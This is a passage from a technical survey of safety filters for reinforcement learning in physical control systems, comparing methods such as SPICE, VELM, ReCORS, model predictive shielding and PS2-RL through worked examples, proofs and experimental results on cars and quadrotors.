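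The absence of collisions is encouraging, but the policy was already safe in 99.5% of scenarios. The filter's horizon is also only 0.8 seconds, while a car travelling at 14 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 1.75 seconds to stop. The basic method guarantees safety only up to the end of that horizon. To extend the guarantee, the paper suggests either a failsafe planner that takes over when the filter finds no safe manoeuvre, or manoeuvres that always end in a safe state. It does not describe using either in the traffic tests, so the inductive argument for indefinite safety does not support their result.

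The quadrotor moved in a vertical plane and had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden area. Its safe action set was convex, so the optimization problem had no binary variables. This is the main reason a projection took only 0.004 seconds, even though the filter solved the original nonlinear problem. The policy trained with the filter never violated a constraint during training and converged after 400,000 steps. A policy trained with a penalty for violations needed two million steps and still entered the forbidden area afterwards.

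### The trajectory safeguard and the tunnel flight

The fourth test compares the method with an earlier filter from *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2020). In RTS, the policy chooses a short trajectory, and a separate controller makes the vehicle follow it. The filter can therefore use a simple planning model instead of the vehicle's full dynamics.

Before deployment, the program computes a zonotope reachable set that covers all trajectories the planning model can produce. At run time, the filter extracts the part of this set for an individual trajectory and checks it for collisions. If the proposed trajectory is unsafe, the filter tests random alternatives and selects the safe one closest to the proposal. Every trajectory ends with the vehicle at rest, so if the filter finds no safe alternative, the vehicle completes the braking phase of its previous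 trajectory. Around stationary obstacles, this provides the lasting guarantee that a fixed horizon lacks.

The real vehicle never follows the planned trajectory exactly, so the reachable set has to include the tracking error. Shao and colleagues estimate this error from sampled cases, and the number of samples grows exponentially with the state dimension. The planning model makes the run-time check easier, but the engineer still has to deal with the full dynamics when bounding the tracking error. A bound from samples is also weaker than a proof, as is a conformance check on recorded data.

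Kochdumper and colleagues used the same trained policy and planning model to fly the quadrotor through 100 tunnels, each 100 m long and filled with random boxes. Their filter replaces the random search with mixed-integer optimisation. Both filters had to intervene in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps (88%). The average correction was 1.13 m/s with optimisation, about 7% smaller than the 1.22 m/s with random sampling.

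This advantage is modest, perhaps because the action has only three components, the peak speeds along three axes. Random samples cover three dimensions fairly well but become sparse as the number of components grows, so optimisation should help more with higher-dimensional actions. The comparison doesn't show whether smaller corrections allowed more flights to reach the goal. Either way, the policy has little control over the flight when the filter overrides it in 88% of time steps.

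### How high "high-dimensional" is

The paper's abstract describes the method as well suited for high-dimensional systems. The test systems have 4, 5, 6 and 10 state variables. The ten-variable system is the planning model for the tunnel. Its variables are time and the position, initial velocity and initial acceleration along each of the three axes. Only time and the three positions change during a manoeuvre. The largest system with ordinary vehicle dynamics is the quadrotor in a vertical plane, which has six variables.

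The theoretical argument for scaling to larger systems is based on the reachability algorithm, whose computing time grows as O(n⁵) with the state dimension n. Going from six to twelve variables multiplies the work by 32, while in grid-based reachability with 31 points per axis, it would multiply the number of grid points by almost 900 million. But the O(n⁵) figure covers only the time needed to compute an enclosure, not how tight the enclosure is. If a strongly nonlinear system needs smaller starting sets to keep the enclosure useful, the number of sets can again grow exponentially.

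All four experiments used precomputed reachable sets, so the reported times cover only the optimisation. For a twelve-dimensional system, the filter would probably have to compute the reachable set at run time, and the paper does not measure how long this takes. The claim about high-dimensional systems is therefore plausible for the algorithm but unproven for the complete filter.

### Later filters with zonotopes

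Several later methods avoid mixed-integer optimisation by checking against a robust control-invariant set instead of individual obstacles. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) compute such a set as a zonotope before training. At each step, they approximate the dynamics around the current state with a linear model and a disturbance zonotope. The filter then finds the closest action whose next reachable set fits inside the invariant set.

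In one dimension, this check is simple. If the invariant set runs from −1 to 1 and the disturbance can shift the state by 0.3 either way, the centre of the next reachable set must lie between −0.7 and 0.7. In higher dimensions, an exact test of whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Walter and colleagues therefore use a stricter test that uses only linear conditions. It may reject a zonotope that fits but never accepts one that does not. Because the centre depends linearly on the action, projection becomes a convex quadratic program.

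They tested this on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system with a battery and a heat pump. On the pendulum, training with projection took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long as training without a filter, though they expect custom software to reduce this overhead. Zonotopes are also symmetric, so if the centre of the safe set is close to a limit on one side, the zonotope cannot extend far on the opposite side, even where there is room.

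Markgraf and colleagues use the same kind of containment conditions. If the safe action set is already available as a zonotope, they only have to check that it contains the corrected action, instead of comparing two sets. The difficulty is then obtaining an invariant set or a safe action set in advance, much as with barrier functions.

Other methods are designed to make the filter intervene less often or less severely. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) projects actions early, before a failsafe controller has to brake or steer abruptly, and reports no safety violations on tasks that include a robot working beside a person. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) applies zonotope reachability to drone flight, using linearised dynamics. Such a filter can guarantee the real drone's safety only if the disturbance set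 covers the linearisation error, which generally grows as the drone moves away from the state around which the model was linearised.

Learned filters have been applied to much larger systems. *FAITH* (2026) trains a safety filter for a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom, or at least 58 state variables if each contributes a position and a speed. At run time, the robot evaluates only the policy and filter networks, without computing a reachable set or solving an optimisation problem. But the filter relies on learned estimates of which states are safe, and the supporting theory assumes that the filter is perfect. The experiments show high task performance and safety where safe behaviour is possible, although the method lacks a set-based filter's proof of safety under every allowed disturbance.

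## Projecting actions with a learned model

The reachable-set filters with proofs use a model whose errors an engineer has bounded in advance. If the controller has to learn the model from its own trials, a filter can still prove an action safe, but only under the learned model, which may be wrong. X-MPSC guarded against this by planning with five neural networks at once. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) introduced SPICE, which instead fits a single model and simplifies it around the current state, so that finding the closest safe action takes only a few small quadratic programs. SPICE usually reduced safety violations during training but did not eliminate them.

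### A model that is linear near the current state

SPICE starts without a model, so a random policy acts unprotected in the first round of training. SPICE then fits a piecewise linear function to the recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. From then on, the filter checks every action before the real system executes it. Training alternates between 10 real episodes, which provide new data for the model, and 70 episodes simulated with the model, which improve the policy.

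At each time step, the filter approximates the model near the current state and the proposed action by

next state = Ax + Bu + c + Δ

where x is the state, u is the action, and each component of Δ is an unknown error between −ε and ε. Such an approximation is accurate only nearby. For example, replacing sin θ with θ causes an error of 0.0013 at 0.2 radians but 0.16 at 1 radian, more than a hundred times as much.

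### Working backwards from the safety rule

Edsger Dijkstra introduced weakest preconditions in the 1970s to reason about computer programs. The weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a required property of its output. If a program adds 1 to x and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. In SPICE, the linear model replaces the program, and the required property is that every state within the horizon obeys the safety rules.

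Anderson and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a car that must not exceed a speed of 1. Its current speed is v₀ = 0.9, and each step changes the speed according to

next v = v + 0.1a + e

where a is the acceleration and the error e lies between −0.01 and 0.01. With a horizon of two steps, the filter works backwards:

1. The rule requires v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≤ 1.
2. Replacing v₂ with its worst case, v₁ + 0.1a₁ + 0.01, gives v₁ ≤ 1 and v₁ + 0.1a₁ + 0.01 ≤ 1.
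3. Replacing v₁ with its worst case, 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01, gives 0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

The conditions simplify to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8, which involve only the two actions. As in a predictive safety filter, only the first action has to be close to the proposal.

If the policy proposes a₀ = 1, the paper gives 0.8 as the projected action. This is correct only if the car cannot brake (a₁ ≥ 0). If it can brake, the closest safe action is 0.9, followed by a₁ = −0.1.

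Obstacles make the safe region non-convex, so SPICE covers it with overlapping convex pieces, such as everything to the left of an obstacle and everything below it. With four pieces and five steps, a plan could pass through the pieces in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways. SPICE considers only plans that stay in one piece, which leaves four quadratic programs. This excludes some safe plans, but the robot can still drive around a corner, because where two pieces overlap, its next plan can use the other piece.

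Unlike a predictive safety filter, SPICE does not require the plan to end in a set from which the system can stay safe. Looking two one-second steps ahead, a filter without this requirement would let the car in front of the wall accelerate at up to 0.67 m/s², after which the car could no longer stop in time. SPICE's safety theorem therefore has to assume that a safe plan exists at every step. When SPICE finds none, a simple backup controller takes over, but it cannot always prevent a violation.

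### How a one-step error grows

A longer horizon would reveal the danger earlier, but a learned model predicts step by step, so its errors build up along the plan, like those that widen a tube. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, give the standard bound. If the error of a single step is at most ε, the error after k steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

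The Lipschitz constant L limits how much one step can magnify the difference between two states. The table shows the bound for ε = 0.01.

| Steps ahead | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

The three cases hardly differ at five steps, but the third is useless at 50. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes L > 1 as normal for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects.

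In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks on linear systems with three state variables. The prediction error soon levelled off for stable systems but grew too fast to plot for unstable ones. They concluded that a system's dynamics affect the error more than anything else they varied, including noise, the number of state variables and the type of network. This is a problem for safety filters because some of the systems they are used on, such as a balanced pole or a hovering quadrotor, are unstable.

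Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkyJEPA* that, for quadrotors, better training objectives and updates during flight reduce the one-step error but do not stop it from accumulating. Song and colleagues avoid repeated predictions by training a network to predict several steps at once, but the function it has to learn can become harder to approximate as the horizon grows. They also use the predictions to train a policy, not to verify its actions.

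A filter measures the real state before each action, so errors accumulate only over its horizon, not the whole flight. But the assumed error bound has to hold at every step. Anderson and colleagues prove that if the model's error stays within ε with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. For δ = 0.01, this minimum is 95% after five steps and 37% after 100.

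For 99% safety over five steps, δ can be at most about 0.2%. The formula printed in the paper would allow a δ of 98%, so it must contain an error. The theorem also requires the linear approximation to cover the learned model's predictions in every state reachable within the horizon, which becomes harder as the horizon grows.

### SPICE in ten control tasks

The ten simulated tasks come from *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), which introduced REVEL, an earlier filter that needs a hand-built model. Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with CPO and CSC-MBPO. CPO is a learning algorithm that limits the expected cost and uses no model. CSC-MBPO is a variant of SPICE in which a neural network estimates each action's long-term risk, and the filter redraws actions until one appears safe. The table gives the number of safety violations during training.

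| Task | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle beside the route | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle on the route | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |

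Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than CSC-MBPO, based on the geometric mean of the ratios for the eight tasks with violations. The 73% figure depends heavily on two tasks, the mountain car and the obstacle beside the route. On the other six, the reduction is only 8% by the same calculation, and on three of them SPICE had more violations than CSC-MBPO. Anderson and colleagues suggest that in these three tasks the linear approximation was too coarse or the danger lay beyond the horizon.

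The horizon was five steps throughout. With a single step, the system often reached states where no safe action was left. Very long horizons also increased violations on some tasks, including cruise control and the mountain car, because the accumulated error allowances became so large that the filter found no acceptable plan and used the backup controller.

SPICE also has to solve its quadratic programs at every time step. Anderson and colleagues do not report the time per projection, but they stopped each training run after 48 hours. They left out MPC-RCE, another model-based method, because it averaged only 162 episodes in two days.

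### Learning a formula and verifying the whole task

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu) extends the horizon to the entire task. Its method, VELM, uses symbolic regression to learn the dynamics as a formula. Unlike ordinary regression, which fits the coefficients of a chosen formula, symbolic regression also searches for the formula itself. VELM builds candidate formulas from variables and constants using the four arithmetic operations, sine and cosine. It modifies and recombines these candidates and keeps those that fit the data best.

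For a cart balancing a pole, the search found

new position = position + 0.02 · speed
new angle = angle + 0.02 · angular speed

The factor 0.02 is the length of a time step in seconds. The formula for the angular speed includes the term 0.3 · cos(θ − 1.58), where θ is the pole's angle. Because 1.58 is close to π/2, this term is nearly 0.3 · sin θ, the effect of gravity on a leaning pole.

Such a formula is much easier to analyse than a neural network. VELM uses Flow*, a program that encloses each reachable set in a polynomial plus an error interval. Enclosing a few sines and products widens the interval only slightly at each step. A neural network contains many more nonlinear operations, and the errors from enclosing them build up over a long task.

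The policy is a neural network, so VELM trains a simpler controller to imitate it. This controller's action is a linear function of the state, with different coefficients at each time step. Training minimises the difference between the controller's actions and the policy's, and penalises any overlap between the computed reachable sets and the unsafe states. It ends only when the overlap is zero and the imitation has stopped improving.

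The linear controller's reachable sets S₀, S₁, …, S_H, one for each time step of the task, form the verified region. At time t, VELM executes the policy's action if all next states possible under the model lie within one of the sets S₀ to S_{t+1}. Otherwise it executes the linear controller's action, so VELM is a replacement method rather than a projection method.

This is safe because if the current state lies in S₃, for example, the linear controller can take the system to S₄, S₅ and so on, all of which Flow* has verified. The set's index never exceeds the number of elapsed time steps, so the sets cannot run out before the task ends. The proof does not cover anything after the task ends.

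### Rebuilding the region as data arrive

VELM adds an error interval of ±ε to the formula, where ε is the largest error in the recorded data. When a new transition falls outside this interval, VELM fits a new formula and a new ε. It also builds a new linear controller and verified region for each updated policy, so the region changes as the policy improves.

Changing the safety filter during training can disrupt learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied filters rebuilt from learned models in small systems with finitely many states. The first model update had the greatest effect. It typically produced a very different filter, so the policy effectively faced a new environment. Reward recovered as the policy adapted.

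Future model errors can exceed the largest one observed so far. VELM detects a faulty model only after the real system has deviated from its predictions, and by then the system may already be in an unsafe state. Its probability guarantee has the same form as SPICE's, but the exponent is the number of steps in the whole task. For 99% safety over 200 steps, the chance that the model's error exceeds ε in any one step must be at most about 1 in 20,000. Wang and Zhu do not estimate this chance for their models. As with SPICE, the first policy acts without protection.

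In practice, VELM did much better than SPICE. Across ten tasks, it had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps, and after the first policy there were almost none. It also intervened less often, in 17% of steps on average compared with 54% for SPICE. On the cart and pole, the rates were 12% and 81%. Wang and Zhu attribute the difference to errors from SPICE's linearisation. (They describe its model as a neural network, although Anderson and colleagues used a piecewise linear function.)

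On nine of the ten tasks, VELM earned about as much reward as the same learning algorithm without safety constraints. The exception was a molecular network with seven state variables, the most that Wang and Zhu mention for any task. VELM intervened in 49% of steps on that task, partly because the system started close to the unsafe region.

VELM took less than 20 minutes on every task to learn the model, train the policy and build the filter. Building the filter took from 10.5 seconds for a swinging pole to 808 seconds for the molecular network. For the obstacle beside the route, REVEL's filter updates took 27,818 seconds, almost eight hours, while VELM took 33 seconds. The two papers probably used different computers, but that is unlikely to explain a more than 800-fold difference.

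### Measuring the model error with conformal prediction

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) estimates the missing probability from data. Its method, ReCORS, uses conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a statistical bound on the next one. ReCORS runs the policy from 1,000 random starting states and compares each run with the model's prediction. For a given time step, it sorts the errors and takes the 901st smallest. The error in a new run at that time step is below this value with probability at least 90%, if the run comes from the same distribution.

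The technique requires no assumptions about the dynamics or the type of model. It also does not need the constant L, because it measures the prediction error directly after each number of steps.

A trajectory is safe only if the bounds hold at every step. One solution is to divide the permitted 10% failure probability equally among the steps. For 50 steps, this leaves 0.2% per step, and the bound becomes the second-largest of the 1,000 errors. Beyond 100 steps, 1,000 runs are too few to give a finite bound. The alternative is to give each trajectory a single score, the largest of its weighted errors, and apply conformal prediction to the scores. In most of the experiments, the two approaches gave nearly the same result.

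To verify a policy, Ma and colleagues simulate it with the learned model from 2,000 new starting states and surround each predicted state with its error bound. A start passes if none of these regions overlaps the unsafe states. If a share p of the N starts passes, their theorem puts the probability of a safe trajectory at no less than

(p − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

Here α = 0.1 is the permitted probability that the error bounds fail, and δ = 0.05 allows for an unrepresentative sample of starts. Even if every start passes, the result is only (1 − 0.03) · 0.9 · 0.95 ≈ 0.83. A smaller α would raise this limit but widen the error bounds, so fewer starts would pass.

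The theorem assumes that the error bounds hold with 90% probability from each start, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over all starts. In the worst case, all the failures occur on starts that passed. This would hardly change the result if every start passed, but if only half did, the proven probability would fall from 0.40 to 0.35.

The seven test settings include lane following, quadrotors with 6 and 12 state variables, and a simulated car with 72 sensor readings. The method can handle this many variables because it only adds a margin based on measured errors around individual simulated trajectories. If the safety rule limits each variable separately, the method can also check each one separately.

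On the cart and pole, ReCORS verified safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five other learning methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On the quadrotors, two of the other methods matched its verified horizon, but only because their drones had learned to stay nearly in place. Part of ReCORS's advantage comes from its training, which rewards policies for small error bounds and a large margin of safety.

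These guarantees apply to a fixed policy, and ReCORS does not correct individual actions. Adding a filter or training further would change which states the system visits, so the bounds might no longer hold. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) addresses this by adjusting the error range during operation. Its filter uses a learned Hamilton-Jacobi value function and switches to a learned safe policy when the range suggests that the proposed action might be unsafe. In simulation, this filter led to fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar situations, but the paper describes its guarantee as soft.

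## Projecting actions with a learned backup policy

A predictive safety filter has to solve a planning problem before every action. If a fixed backup policy supplies the plan, the filter only has to simulate that policy and check where the system ends up. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train such a backup policy by reinforcement learning, then use it to project the actions of a second policy that performs the task. Their method, PS2-RL, kept a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables below a ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes and took less than a millisecond per action. It doesn't compute a large invariant set in advance, but it needs an exact model and a small verified region where the backup policy can end.

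### One simulation per action

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced a simpler forerunner for systems with known dynamics and no disturbances. When the policy proposes an action, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates one time step with the proposed action.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
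3. If the simulation reaches a terminal set without breaking a safety rule, the shield executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the backup policy's action.

For the car in front of the wall, the backup policy could be full braking and the terminal set could be a standstill. When the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 5 m/s, the simulation shows that it could no longer stop in time after one second at the proposed acceleration of 1 m/s². The shield therefore rejects the proposal and brakes at 2 m/s².

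The proof is again by induction. A state is recoverable if the backup policy safely reaches the terminal set from it within N steps. An accepted action leads to a recoverable state because the shield checks this before accepting the action. After a rejected action, the system follows the backup policy from a state that was already recoverable, so the next state is recoverable too.

Verifying a policy in advance means covering every state the system might visit, while the shield checks only the state the system is about to enter. This check takes one simulation of N steps whether the system has 4 variables or 40, although each step takes longer in the larger system. The simulation also makes new surroundings easier to handle because it only has to include the obstacles that are there now. A proof in advance for every arrangement of obstacles would have to treat their positions as extra state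 variables. However, a single trajectory is sufficient only because the model has no disturbances.

Bastani trains a neural network to steer the system towards an equilibrium, such as a walking robot standing upright. Near the equilibrium, the system switches to a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller whose action is a linear function of the state. A sum-of-squares program finds a region in which this controller keeps the system safe forever.

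The test system was a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables. The cart had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of upright. Without the shield, the learned policy was safe in runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, but almost none of the visited states were safe in runs of 1,000 steps. With the shield, all visited states were safe at both run lengths, though the cart travelled less far in the short runs than it did without the shield. A shield without the learned recovery policy was equally safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the terminal set. The sum-of-squares program used a polynomial approximation of the cart's dynamics, so the formal guarantee does not strictly cover this experiment.

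### From a yes-or-no test to a projection

Model predictive shielding replaces unsafe actions, so a car whose controller selects slightly too much speed gets full braking. Backup control barrier functions use the same kind of simulation to project actions instead. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) explain in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that the recoverable states form a control-invariant set, because the backup policy always leads from one recoverable state to another. The set is implicit, and a simulation can check whether a given state belongs to it without computing its boundary.

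The barrier function h(x) is the smallest safety margin along the simulated trajectory, including the margin by which the trajectory ends inside the terminal set. For the braking car, the distance to the wall is smallest when the car stops, which gives h = d − v²/4.

To project an action, the filter must also know how the action would change the simulated trajectory. The sensitivity matrix Ψ(τ) describes how each state variable τ seconds into the simulation responds to a small change in each state variable now. It starts as the identity matrix and follows

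rate of change of Ψ = J · Ψ,

where J contains the derivatives of the system's dynamics under the backup policy. Let l be the distance to failure, x_τ the simulated state after τ seconds and u_b the backup policy's current action. The barrier condition at that point of the trajectory can then be written as

∇l(x_τ) · Ψ(τ) g(x)(u − u_b) + α(l(x_τ)) ≥ 0.

This condition is linear in the action u, so projection is a quadratic program. If the simulation succeeds, l is never negative along it, and u = u_b satisfies every such condition. A similar condition keeps the end of the simulation in the terminal set, and u_b satisfies it for a suitable α. The program therefore always has a solution within the action limits. An ordinary barrier function ensures this only if its set is control-invariant. The method can also limit position directly, because an acceleration changes future positions even though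 it does not change the current one.

For the car, the simulation brakes for 2.5 seconds. After τ seconds the distance is 10 − 5τ + τ², and each additional 1 m/s of initial speed would reduce it by τ metres. With α(l) = l, the condition becomes

a ≤ (10 − 5τ + τ²)/τ − 2.

The limit is +4 m/s² at τ = 1, zero at τ = 2 and −0.5 at τ = 2.5. The filter therefore changes the proposed +1 to −0.5, as the explicit barrier function did.

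Chen and colleagues compared the resulting sets for a lane-keeping car with three state variables. The Hamilton-Jacobi set was the largest, the backup set was smaller, and a sum-of-squares set for the same backup policy was the smallest. With a more aggressive backup policy that braked to a standstill, the backup set was almost identical to the Hamilton-Jacobi set. The simulation took 1.4 milliseconds and the quadratic program took 3.6. For a quadrotor with 16 state variables, the times were 4.9 and 28 milliseconds, but Chen and colleagues reported no safety results for it.

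Even a good backup policy can make the filter too cautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods check whether the backup manoeuvre is safe, not whether the learned policy would be safe if it continued. Suppose a car can cross a railway track well before the next train, but its backup policy is to brake. Once the car is close, braking would leave it standing on the track, so the filter stops it from crossing. A related method, gatekeeper, also simulates switching to the backup policy later, for example on the far side of the track. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the learned action in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

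### Training the backup policy

PS2-RL first trains a backup policy to reach the terminal set quickly and safely. An episode ends with a reward of 1 if the system reaches the terminal set and 0 if it breaks a safety rule first. With discount factor β, reaching the set after k steps is worth βᵏ. For β = 0.99, that is 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100.

A policy that always takes the fastest safe route recovers the largest possible set of states within any given horizon. The trained network only approximates this policy, but its mistakes shrink the recoverable set without making it unsafe. If the network steers towards a crash in simulation, the starting state does not count as recoverable. The network therefore does not need to be verified, unlike a learned barrier function.

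For a simplified car with three state variables, the trained policy could recover 33% of the states in the region of interest within one second, compared with 23% for an LQR. With a three-second horizon, a newly trained policy covered 98% of the Hamilton-Jacobi set on a slice at 5 m/s.

A grid over the quadrotor's ten variables would be too large for such a comparison, so Yun and colleagues sampled 3,584 states around the planned flight path. The trained policy recovered from 84% of them within two seconds, while a hand-designed controller recovered from 60%. Close to the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. These results apply to the states that matter for this flight, not to the whole ten-dimensional space.

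*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) instead enlarges the verified terminal set. *RECREG* (2026) trains the task and backup policies at the same time, but its filter relies on a changing estimate of which states are safe and uses action replacement.

### Training the task policy behind the projection

PS2-RL then freezes the backup policy and trains the task policy. Every action passes through the quadratic program, which Yun and colleagues call the control-invariant layer. Its solver is differentiable, so policy updates can account for the effect of the projection.

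The program has one unknown per action component. It has one inequality for each safety rule at each simulated point, one for the terminal set, and two for the limits of each action component. The quadrotor's simulation has 101 points, so with one rule and four action components there are 101 + 1 + 8 = 110 inequalities. Two more walls bring the total to 312.

In an ablation on the quadrotor, using the best of ten trained policies, the policy crossed the ceiling in every episode when the layer was removed after training. Adding the layer to a policy trained without it gave perfect safety, but the policy trained with the layer had 41–45% lower tracking errors.

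### What the safety theorem assumes

The theorem holds for any task policy, trained or not. The projected policy never breaks a safety rule at a time step if the following conditions hold:

- A controller within the action limits keeps the system in the terminal set forever.
- The system starts in a state that the backup policy can recover within the horizon.
- The model is exact and has no disturbances, the action enters it linearly, and the action limits form a convex set.
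- The barrier conditions hold along the entire simulated trajectory.

To extend the guarantee to the time between steps, the dynamics must also be smooth enough and the steps short enough.

An engineer still has to verify the terminal set. Yun and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small ellipsoid around a suitable equilibrium always works. The ellipsoid must lie within the constraint set, the LQR's commands inside it must respect the action limits, and the nonlinear dynamics must not carry the system out of it. For the sets in their experiments, they report calculations for the first two conditions but no bound for the nonlinear dynamics. A sum-of-squares program like Bastani's could check the third condition for polynomial dynamics.

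The filter enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled points. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that this relaxes the true implicit set, so a trajectory may violate a constraint between samples. Chen and colleagues explain how to bound this error, but the constraints given for PS2-RL include no margin for it. At 50 samples per second and a maximum downward acceleration of 5g, a quadrotor trajectory whose samples are all below the ceiling can exceed it by at most 2.5 mm.

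The formula for Ψ assumes that the backup policy's actions change smoothly with the state, but PS2-RL switches from the network to the LQR at the edge of the terminal set, where their actions may differ. The computed sensitivities can therefore be wrong for trajectories that cross this edge.

The requirement for an exact model is the most restrictive in practice. The quadrotor model, for example, assumes that the vehicle reaches any commanded rotation rate instantly. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics and hardware tests as future work. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) extends the underlying barrier method to uncertain dynamics, but the PS2-RL experiments do not use this extension.

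### Tests in a lane and under a ceiling

In both tasks, the path to be followed deliberately broke the safety rules. The three-variable car had to follow a curve that swung 2.5 m to either side of the lane's centre, but the safety limit was 1.8 m. Any safe controller therefore has a root-mean-square error of at least about 0.35 m. The quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop with a full flip, and the top of the loop was 0.5 m above the ceiling.

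Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 episodes. They ran SAC, a standard learning algorithm, with a penalty of 1 or 1,000 per violation. SAC-Lagrangian limits the expected cost, as CPO does. The errors in the table are averages over the middle half of the training runs.

| Method | Car, sideways error | Car, safe episodes | Quadrotor, position error | Quadrotor, safe episodes |
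|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| CBF-RL with its filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
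| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

The high-penalty policies were almost as safe as PS2-RL, with a worst ceiling violation of only 4 mm, but they had no safety guarantee and about twice the tracking error. The learned backup policy accounts for much of PS2-RL's accuracy, since replacing it with a hand-designed one also roughly doubled the error. CBF-RL did poorly on the quadrotor partly because its barrier condition involved only thrust, so the filter could not use the vehicle's rotation to avoid the ceiling.

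Model predictive shielding left the lane in 2.2% of episodes, by up to 0.67 m, although Bastani's theorem rules this out if its assumptions hold. Yun and colleagues suspect that rapid switching between the two policies was the cause. The starting states may also have contributed, because the tests drew them from states that PS2-RL's backup policy could recover from, and the shield's own recovery policy may have failed from some of them.

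With two more walls, PS2-RL again had no violations in 10,000 episodes, and the quadrotor's position error rose to 0.74 m. The next table gives the computing times on one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor.

| Task | State dimension | Backup training | Task training | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a lane | 3 | 14 min | 4.35 h | 0.34 ms |
| Quadrotor, ceiling | 10 | 40 min | 12.75 h | 0.62 ms |
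| Quadrotor, ceiling and walls | 10 | 43 min | 14.38 h | 0.82 ms |

The time per action includes the simulation, the sensitivities and the quadratic program. The planning filters that used learned models needed seconds per action for a twelve-variable drone, but they had to compute tubes around their plans, whereas PS2-RL follows a single trajectory of an exact model.

### What still grows with the state dimension

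The sensitivity matrix has n² entries for n state variables. Updating it along N simulated steps takes on the order of Nn³ operations, so going from 10 to 20 variables multiplies the work by only eight. The filter needs only the effect of the current dynamics and of each action component, not the full matrix. Computing just these effects would take about Nn²(m + 1) operations, where m is the number of action components. This would roughly halve the work for the quadrotor. Yun and colleagues leave this improvement to future work.

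The size of the quadratic program does not depend on n. Adding the walls nearly tripled the number of inequalities, but the time per action rose by only 32%.

Training the backup policy is harder to express as a formula. For the quadrotor, Yun and colleagues had to choose training states around the planned loop and gradually shift the training towards the ceiling. For the walls, they needed a new terminal set, more groups of training states and a newly trained backup policy. The theory does not guarantee that, in a larger system, the trained policy will recover from any minimum number of states outside the terminal set. If it recovers from few, the filter remains safe but tightly restricts what the task policy can do.

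Verifying the terminal set also becomes harder as the number of state variables grows. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit of sum-of-squares methods at around eight to ten. A smaller terminal set may be easier to verify because the dynamics are closer to linear within it. But the backup policy then needs more time to reach the set, which requires a longer simulation and more inequalities.

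## Verifying the whole controller before deployment

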